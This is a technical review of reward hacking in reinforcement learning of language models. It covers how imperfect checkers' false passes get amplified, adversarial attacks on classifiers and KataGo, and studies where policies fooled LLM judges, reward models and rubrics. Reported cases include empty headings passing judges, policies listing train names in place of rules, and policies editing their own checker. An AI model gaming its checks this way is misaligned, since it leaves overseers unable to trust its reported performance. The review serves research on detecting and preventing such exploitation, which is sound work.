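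The first term is "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive if moving in the direction G − N, which favours good solutions over rejected ones, helps false passes even more than it helps good solutions. For example, if good solutions tend to be more polished than rejected ones, and false passes are more polished still, a policy that learns polish from its good solutions will drift towards false passes. If false passes instead resemble rejected solutions, leakage is negative, because learning to avoid rejected solutions also suppresses false passes.

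The policy can produce correct outputs more often even while q, the share of passing outputs that are wrong, is growing. This happens when the gain from higher total acceptance exceeds the loss from the shift towards false passes. If the loss is larger, correct outputs become less common.

### The smallest case

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs: one good pass, one false pass and one reject. The policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of p is p(1 − q)(1 − p) for the good pass's logit and pq(1 − p) for the false pass's logit. Each is just the output's own probability times (1 − p), so the more common of the two gets the larger push. The log-odds of the false pass to the good pass are the difference between their logits, which changes at the rate

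p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The false pass gains on the good one only if it starts as more than half of the passes.

For example, if the good pass starts at 10% and the false pass at 1%, the bad share starts at 9% and falls to about 0.7% by the time acceptance reaches 97%. With the starting probabilities swapped, the bad share rises from 91% to over 99%. The gradient magnifies any initial lead, whereas the idealized optimum in the previous section kept the ratio of false to good passes fixed.

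The threshold of one half applies when there is a single correct output, but most tasks have many. If each output has its own logit, training raises the probability of the most common passing output relative to all the others. For example, if ten correct solutions have a probability of 1% each and one false pass has 2%, the false pass would become more likely relative to each of them, even though it starts as only 17% of passes. A shortcut that always takes the same form therefore has an advantage over correct solutions that take many forms. Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all pattern among correct solutions.

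In a real model, outputs also share features, so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of others like it. Moya and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated policy that learns one weight per feature. On the feature that separates the two kinds of pass, false passes average +1, good passes −1, and rejects a value μ that the experimenters choose. At the start of training, leakage is −2(1 + μ) and hack bias is 4q, so the bad share grows if

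q > (1 + μ)/2

With rejects halfway between the two kinds of pass (μ = 0), the bad share grows if it starts above 50%, as in the three-output case. With μ = −0.5, the rejects are closer to the good passes and this threshold drops to 25%, while with μ = 0.5 it rises to 75%. With μ = −1.5, the bad share grows from any starting value. Training moves the policy away from whatever the gate rejects, so if the rejects look like good work, that movement favours the false passes. On hard tasks, rejects probably often do look like good work, since many are honest attempts that failed.

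As the formula implies, the change in correctness depended on the starting share, q. With μ = −0.5, correctness and acceptance rose together when q started at 10%. When q started at 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and when it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also ran GRPO on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the gate checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it produced a false pass. In 20 rounds of training, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run sampled only 320 outputs, but the researchers had first trained the model on demonstrations of copying, and false passes already made up 56% of passes at the start.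 The result is consistent with the theory but does not test where the threshold lies.

The condition is hard to apply directly. It holds only at the current policy, and the three directions change during training. Calculating them also requires knowing which passes are false, which is impossible to tell from the training record alone.

### Injecting errors into an exact checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors in a setting where they could measure true performance at every step. The task was arithmetic with decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. The researchers then added chosen errors to the checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table gives the share of new questions that each model answered correctly at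 the first attempt:

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false passes, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false blocks, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Blocks correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing an agreeable opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
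| Passes anything containing a programming language's name | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three kinds of damage: delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up near the clean result. In a plateau, true performance improves and then stalls. In a collapse, true performance falls, in their runs almost to zero. Random errors and systematic false blocks mostly caused delays, although OLMo ended well short of the clean result with 50% random false blocks. Only systematic false passes caused plateaus and collapses. Repeating the main runs with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern.

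Systematic false blocks did little harm even in an extreme case. One version of the checker blocked every correct answer written in English, so the false-block rate started at almost 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both then learned arithmetic.

Approximate answers led to a plateau because, by about step 50, nearly every output fell within the tolerance. All outputs in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from.

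The two trigger words show why a false pass can do more than stall learning. Each model adopted the behaviour that usually accompanies the word, rather than just inserting the word into an otherwise unchanged answer. The opening word leads into an ordinary worked solution, so the models went on doing mostly correct arithmetic. The programming language's name leads into code, so rewarding it taught the models to stop calculating and instead write code they could not run and make up its output.

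A lower false-pass rate at the start did not guarantee a better result. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance band by accepting near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. The gate then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained models were worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided band rewards consistent overestimates or underestimates, while a two-sided band is centred on the right answer.

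### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern. Take a sample of outputs from the starting policy, calculate each output's advantage using the exact checker, and average over the outputs that contain the pattern:

C = (sum of true advantages of outputs with the pattern) / (number of such outputs)

C is positive if outputs with the pattern are right more often than the others in their groups, and negative if they are right less often.

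They measured this for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs before training, and then ran about 60 training runs, each with a checker that passed anything containing one particular phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
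| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. Rarer phrases with a negative value tended to die out, because the policy learned the task faster than it learned the phrase. Phrases with a positive value led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct solutions until the gate passed nearly everything. This resembles Moya and colleagues' leakage, in which learning to do the task also makes false passes more likely.

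J would not have predicted the collapse in the first row. The checker rejected no correct answers, and at most about 15% of wrong answers contained the phrase, so J started at about 0.85. If the errors were random, a J that high would predict only slightly slower learning.

### What to measure before a run

The easiest quantity to measure is how often the starting policy produces false passes. Zhang measured this on a set of short Python tasks whose original tests, about three per task, were known to miss bugs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set of about 100. The counts predicted which tasks would later reward false passes, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

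However, training did not amplify these errors. False passes were at their long-run level within the first steps and did not increase over 400 steps. On new tasks, a model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than one trained with the larger set. This may be because the false passes had no common trigger. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so learning to produce one would have helped little with producing the next. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model, or one trained for longer, might find a property that the false passes share. A practitioner who finds false passes in a sample should therefore check whether one behaviour produces many of them.

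Even for a known loophole, the initial rate of exploitation is not enough to predict when it will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with two detectable loopholes. They recorded the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploited a loophole. Some policies that exploited loopholes more often at the start reached this point later than policies that did so less often. The timing also depended on the learning rate, and takeover came earlier with more outputs per prompt or when training moved from easy tasks to hard ones.

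Small pilot runs gave better predictions. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the median takeover step for a model with 4 billion. The average error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five full runs of the larger model. The method requires a detector for the loophole, so it can't predict a false pass that nobody knows about.

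Some policies never produce the behaviour that triggers a checker's error. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming language's name during training, so the error that had destroyed the other models had no effect on it. Finding no examples in a modest sample is weaker evidence that an error is harmless, for the reasons given in the previous section.

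Measuring conditional advantage requires trusted labels for outputs with and without the behaviour. Suppose an expert grades 1,000 outputs for prompts of similar difficulty. Of the 100 that show the behaviour, 10 are right, and of the other 900, 270 are right. Overall accuracy is 28%, with a standard deviation of 0.45, so C is about (0.10 − 0.28)/0.45 = −0.4. At a frequency of 10%, that is a serious warning, whereas a positive value would be a milder one because it points to a plateau. The measurement applies to one starting policy and should be repeated for a new one. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the agreeable opening word led to a much lower plateau than for the base model, and approximate answers caused collapse instead of a plateau at most tolerances. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little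 training signal for improvement.

Honest passes have to be counted separately for each prompt, because where the policy finds no correct solution, only false passes can be rewarded. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which policies could modify their own checker. The policies tried this early, failed and stopped, but later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. A low rate of cheating early in such a run is therefore poor evidence about the rest of it. A practical test is to sample each training prompt 16 or more times, apply the trusted check to whatever passes, and count the prompts with no honest pass. The count should also cover the hardest prompts in the later stages of a curriculum.

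## What adversarial examples teach about gates, and where the comparison fails

In 2013, image recognition researchers found that a network that classified ordinary images well failed on almost identical images once someone had searched for the right small changes. These altered images, called adversarial examples, showed that a checker can be much less accurate under search than it is on average. Much of what the field has learned since then applies to gates, but some of it doesn't, because a policy in training searches differently from an attacker who has a copy of the checker.

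### Right on average, wrong under search

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimizer to find the smallest change that would alter its answer. Two of their networks for handwritten digits misread about 1.6% of test images. Optimized changes, typically 6% of the brightness range per pixel, were enough to make both networks misread every training image. Larger random noise caused no errors in these two networks, and noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left 51% of answers right.

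Szegedy and colleagues describe the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling near an image rarely hits, so a test set gives almost no information about them. Similarly, a gate's low false-pass rate on a random sample of outputs puts no upper limit on its false-pass rate among outputs that a search has selected.

Images altered to fool one network often fooled others too, including some with a different design or different training data. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described small patterns that each change a network's answer on most natural images. Such a pattern is the image counterpart of a systematic error, since it works almost regardless of what else the input contains.

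### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple model has this weakness. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the best choice is to raise every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total rise is

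ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

A 28-by-28-pixel image has n = 784. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, its score can rise by 3.9. If the model accepts any score above zero, an image that scored −2 can pass with a score of 1.9, although no pixel's brightness has changed by more than a tenth of the full range.

Suppose instead that the direction of each change is random and all the weights have the same size. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is ε × m × √n, or 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the searched effect. The chance that random directions raise the score by the 2 points needed is below 1 in 10^44. The searched effect grows with n and the random effect with √n, so the gap widens as inputs get larger.

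A linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered in this way with ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to share the problem, and the same method, applied to a deep network's gradient, gave an error rate of 89.4%. A model that judges text may have a similar weakness if its score adds up many weak signals, such as tone, layout and words typical of careful work. An output could then pass by improving a little on each signal without being any more correct.

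### Verdicts are enough to search with

These attacks used the gradient, which requires access to the network's weights. But keeping the weights private and returning only pass or fail does not make a gate safe. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed this with an attack that uses only the classifier's final decision, and applied it to two commercial image-recognition systems. The attack starts from a heavily altered image that already fools the classifier and shrinks the alteration step by step, keeping only steps after which the image still fools it. Later methods such as *ADBA* (2024) need fewer queries.

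Withholding the score therefore slows the search but does not prevent it. Reinforcement learning can also learn from pass/fail verdicts alone, and a large run collects millions of them.

### Defences and the attacks that came after them

The most obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the 89.4% error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. As the linear example shows, random noise hardly changes the score, so training on it corrects little.

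Many other defences looked strong at first. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless to attackers, for example by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by randomly changing the input. This stopped attacks that follow the gradient but left the classifier's errors in place. Using attacks that worked around these obstacles, the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

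"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists signs that a defence has only hidden useful gradients from the attacker and left the errors in place. For example, an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it, random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed, or allowing larger changes to the input does not raise the attack's success rate.

Two years later, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defences they chose, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it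 to the new one. No single attack worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of test can't be fully automated.

A gate's developer can easily make the same mistake by collecting the outputs that the last version wrongly passed, confirming that the new version rejects them, and reporting a low false-pass rate. That rate only measures how the new gate handles outputs the old policy found, whereas the next policy will train against the new gate.

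Adversarial training has a related limit. It protects mainly against the attacks used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training against attacks under one measure of distortion gives only limited protection against attacks under others. Tramèr and colleagues note that if the training attack often fails to find errors, the trained model will not resist a stronger one. Some of the combined defences they tested were less robust than adversarial training alone.

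### KataGo: beating a superhuman system with a weak policy

The Go program KataGo is a closer comparison than images, which differ from model outputs in many ways. KataGo plays far better than any human when it can search ahead, and its opponent can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights or gradients.

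The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into ending the game early while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of KataGo's training computation. The researchers then added a rule that blocked the trick and trained again. The second adversary found a different weakness: KataGo builds a large ring of stones and fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. This adversary loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Its training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

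An adversary starting with random weights almost never beats KataGo, so it would have had little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose. This series of easier gates solved the problem of finding a first false pass. The adversary could not have learned to outplay KataGo honestly with a fraction of the computation, so exploiting an error was the only practical way to win. A policy training on prompts it cannot solve is in a similar position.

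KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with the dangerous ring. The fix worked against the original attack. The version released in May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer.

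| Defender | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, new attacks added to training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
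| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from the 65% in the table to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The separate attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won 4% once the defender examined 4,096 positions. But every defender lost often to some new adversary, and training the adversaries usually took much less compute than training the defenders.

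Most of the new attacks were variations on the original ring, with a different size or different stones inside. People see these as one trick and defend against all of them in much the same way, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular versions. A developer who retrains a judge on known false passes should therefore expect it to do better on those than on close variants. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

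### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers have become more robust since the early attacks, but attacks still work. The usual benchmark is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks. Its best-known setting uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The strongest defence in Athalye's 2018 study kept 47% accuracy at almost the same limit. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an incomplete list of results, gives 71.1% for a model from 2023, which means the model still gets nearly three in ten photographs wrong after changes that most people would not notice.

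Progress on this benchmark seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, counts 98 models in the CIFAR-10 setting, the newest from 2024. Larger models and more training data do help. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. It also cites results in which shifting an image's colours while preserving its brightness cut accuracy below 10%, and reports that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

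These figures apply only to changes within a fixed limit. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within some limit alters the answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on such guarantees, describes the field's history as a cycle in which each defence counters specific attacks and is then defeated by others.

### How a policy's search differs from an attacker's

A policy can learn to exploit the gate's errors without intending to, because the update reinforces whatever passed. But while an attacker looks only for errors, training gives just as much reward for passes earned by doing the task. Where such passes are common, learning to do the task may be the easier way to earn reward. The attacks on images and on KataGo offered no such alternative to exploiting errors.

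The policy also has to sample a false pass before training can reinforce it. An attacker with the gradient can construct an input that no model would write. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) compare the two kinds of text using perplexity, which is the inverse of the average probability that a model gives each token (a word or part of a word). Strings from gradient-based attacks on language models have perplexities of a million to a hundred million, while those that Li and colleagues found by searching a judge's own output distribution have perplexities of 1 to 100.

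A five-token string with a perplexity of 10 under the policy has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a run of 5.3 million outputs would contain it about 53 times. At a perplexity of a million, the probability is 1 in 10^30, and a run would almost certainly not sample the string by chance. Making this less likely string half of the policy's outputs would also take at least 34 nats of KL divergence, compared with about 5 for the string with a perplexity of 10.

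Training could still reach an improbable string in stages if shorter or partial versions earned some reward. A learned score can give this partial credit, but a strict pass/fail check gives none until the output passes. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) used reinforcement learning without requiring readable text, and found meaningless outputs that reward models score highly. However, a policy that starts from ordinary language, with a KL penalty for moving away from it, is much more likely to find the checker's errors on ordinary language.

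In another respect, the policy has more freedom than someone attacking an image classifier, who keeps the change small so that the correct answer stays the same. A policy can write anything, including a response that skips the task, answers a different question or consists of a single sentence. A gate that resists every small change to a wrong solution may still accept all of these. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish between strings that replace the whole response, strings appended to a wrong solution, and whatever a policy finds in training. They warn that the error rate on replacement strings does not estimate how often the third kind will occur.

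Gradient search is therefore a poor guide to which errors the policy will reach in training. It finds errors that the policy will never reach, and if it is limited to small additions, it misses errors that the policy can reach easily.

### A reward model that resisted gradients but not training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of search against the same checkers. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. In the gradient attack, they optimized up to 100 tokens added to eight flawed solutions to competition problems to raise the score. They then used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the reward model's score alone.

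| Reward model | Score of flawed solutions | Score after adding 100 optimized tokens | Reward in training | Policy's accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.95 | above 0.8 | 4% at most |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0% |

A developer relying on the gradient attack would have chosen the Qwen model, since the added tokens made its scores worse. Yet the policy reached this model's maximum reward within the first 100 steps by writing one introductory sentence and no mathematics.

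The Qwen model sets a solution's reward to the score of its worst step, which explains much of the difference. The attack added tokens before a flawed solution but left the solution in place, so the tokens could raise the reward only by changing how the model scored the flawed step. The policy could instead leave out the solution and write text with no mathematical claims, which contains no wrong step.

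A search without gradients also succeeded where a search with gradients failed, which is one of Athalye's warning signs. This does not prove that the gradients were misleading, since the two searches could produce different outputs. In either case, the failed gradient search was not evidence that the reward model was safe to train against.

When trained against the Skywork model, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues reworded these solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from style. In an earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions had changed the score by only 0.02 on average, which suggested that style hardly mattered. That test used a larger Skywork model, so the comparison is not exact, but it fits the general pattern that style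 can have little effect on a checker's scores for ordinary outputs even when the particular style that training finds raises them.

The experiments were small, and the problems were so hard for the policy that it could earn almost no reward by solving them. A stronger policy might have improved at mathematics before finding either shortcut. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless count the Qwen result among several cases in which a checker's measured quality poorly predicted what happened in training.

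A much simpler test had hinted at the Qwen model's weakness. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer matched it lowered the score by 0.85 on average, while deleting the question lowered it by only 0.07. The reward model is therefore probably checking for visible mistakes rather than progress on the problem, and an output that attempts nothing has no visible mistakes.

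## What happened when models were trained against tests and judges

The reward model that gave full marks to text with no mathematics had no answer key. Judging is easier with an answer key, since the judge only has to compare two answers, but policies have learned to make such judges accept empty replies too.

### Replies with nothing in them

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, sampling four responses to each. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times larger. It received the question, the reference answer and the response, and replied yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When given 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94% of them with the same short heading, of the kind that usually introduces a worked solution, and nearly all the rest with some other opening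 phrase. The judge passed about 90% of these replies.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have flagged this judge. On 500 normal answers, it agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Yet when Zhao and colleagues tried ten replies without content on five sets of questions, the judge passed 67% of them on average. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family passed 13%. The researchers suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare its own solution, rather than the response, with the answer key. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the false-pass rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero, but on open-ended reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

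The run had a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.01, which could hardly have prevented the collapse. If the starting policy wrote the bare heading once in 10,000 outputs, raising that to 94% would take at least 8.4 nats by the formula given earlier. The resulting penalty would be about 0.08, compared with a reward of about 0.9 for the reply.

This was one run, and the same kind of gate does not always cause a collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 runs trained on mathematics problems against a yes/no judge collapsed, mostly to empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

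Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared several gates on the same task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. One gate used only rules to compare the final answer with the key. The others applied the rules first and asked a model about any answer that the rules had rejected. The trusted check was GPT-4o, which graded responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.93. The table shows four of the gates, with each policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks:

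| Model used after the rules | Benchmark average | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 | Yes, from about step 450 |
| general-verifier, another fine-tuned model | 57.0 | No |

The rules alone accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected 5% to 12% of correct ones, depending on the dataset. Adding a model recovered some of those correct answers, which probably explains the gain of about two points. The false rejections therefore hurt training here, although the policy still learned a great deal under the rules alone, starting from an average of 41.0.

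Fine-tuning raised the small verifier's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on the answers in a fixed test set that the rules had rejected. But around step 450, after some 3.7 million outputs, the training reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's grades, which later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long gibberish. The same verifier failed at about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and at about step 200 on general science questions. The policy trained on the science questions scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training with the rules alone.

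A fifth gate used xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. Huang and colleagues argue that a policy can learn to influence a verifier's written reasoning, so they recommend discriminative verifiers. The result is encouraging, but xVerify-3B also has twice as many parameters as the verifier that failed and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving out the reasoning.

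### A checker that was right about every label

A policy can also exploit a gate that works as written. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of several trains, is told which ones go east, and has to write a logical rule that explains why. The rule might be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. The gate runs the rule and checks that it labels every train correctly. A response that just lists the eastbound trains by name also labels every train correctly, so it passes.

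The trusted check renames the trains and runs the response again. A real rule still works because the cars keep their colours, but a list of the old names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model with the same recipe, one against the original gate and one against the renaming check. Under the original gate, the training reward and the trusted reward began to diverge at about step 250, and Gupta and Joshi report a gap of 3.5 points out of 10 at step 500. Under the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. Each gate had only one run, but the trusted check is exact and doesn't rely on another model's judgment.

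Helff and colleagues also found the shortcut in released models. It appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5 family and in Olmo 3, all trained with verifiable rewards, but never in the GPT-4 family or Ministral. Since these models differ in many other ways, the comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment. The counts by difficulty are more informative, with 40 shortcuts on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder levels. For GPT-5-mini, the count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models therefore seem to use the shortcut when the rule is hard to find, and extra thinking time can go into finding the shortcut. Some responses also disguised the list as a rule, so a filter that rejects plain lists would miss them.

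### Rubrics with weak judges, strong judges and missing criteria

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often write a rubric that splits the judgment into separate criteria. A judge model passes or fails the response on each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria passed.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, using medical or science questions and either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The trusted check was a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

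| Questions and judge | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all verdicts | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The figures before training give wrong credits as a share of all verdicts, including verdicts on criteria that the response met. The false-pass rate, which covers only criteria that the response did not meet, was therefore higher. The figures were also a poor guide to how often new credits would be wrong once training began. With the weak medical judge, one in ten verdicts was a wrong credit before training, but four in ten of the first new credits were wrong.

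Part of that 39% may be noise, because an inconsistent judge can reject a criterion at one checkpoint and credit it at the next even if the policy has learned nothing. The rise to 65% is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the starting level. Results on HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers, support this. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint. In repeats of the medical run with the weak judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the wrong share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

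Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the response had met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge had treated something absent or only implied as if the response had stated it. In the other 29%, it had accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. Training therefore produced more of the kinds of responses that the judge had wrongly credited from the start, rather than exploiting a new kind of error.

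The strong judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. Strong judges rated the trained policy's responses higher when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's higher when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy had improved on completeness and on criteria that require something to be present, but its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. As with the train puzzles, the gate could check every item correctly and still reward worse work. The link to particular kinds of criteria is only a correlation.

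The same study describes a warning sign that requires no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric visible, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those responses drops when the rubric is hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. With the weak judges, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost until the end.

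### Planted biases that a policy did and did not find

Real judges have many faults at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and healthcare questions. One judge scored quality, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a particular layout. The first judge's score alone served as the trusted check. A response could earn reward without the feature, unlike with a strict pass/fail check, but training still favors responses that exploit the bias.

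The eight runs paired each of four biases with each of two datasets. The policy exploited the bias in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The two exceptions were the blessing phrases on instruction-following tasks and the layout on healthcare questions, which the policy never adopted. Exploiting the bias clearly hurt performance on related tasks. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1.

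To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones and below 1 if it was less common. The ratio ranged from 0.53 to 1.09 in the six exploited runs, and the feature tended to take over later in runs with lower ratios (rank correlation −0.83). Six runs are few, but the result fits the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues measured for injected errors, in which a feature spreads because it accompanies good work.

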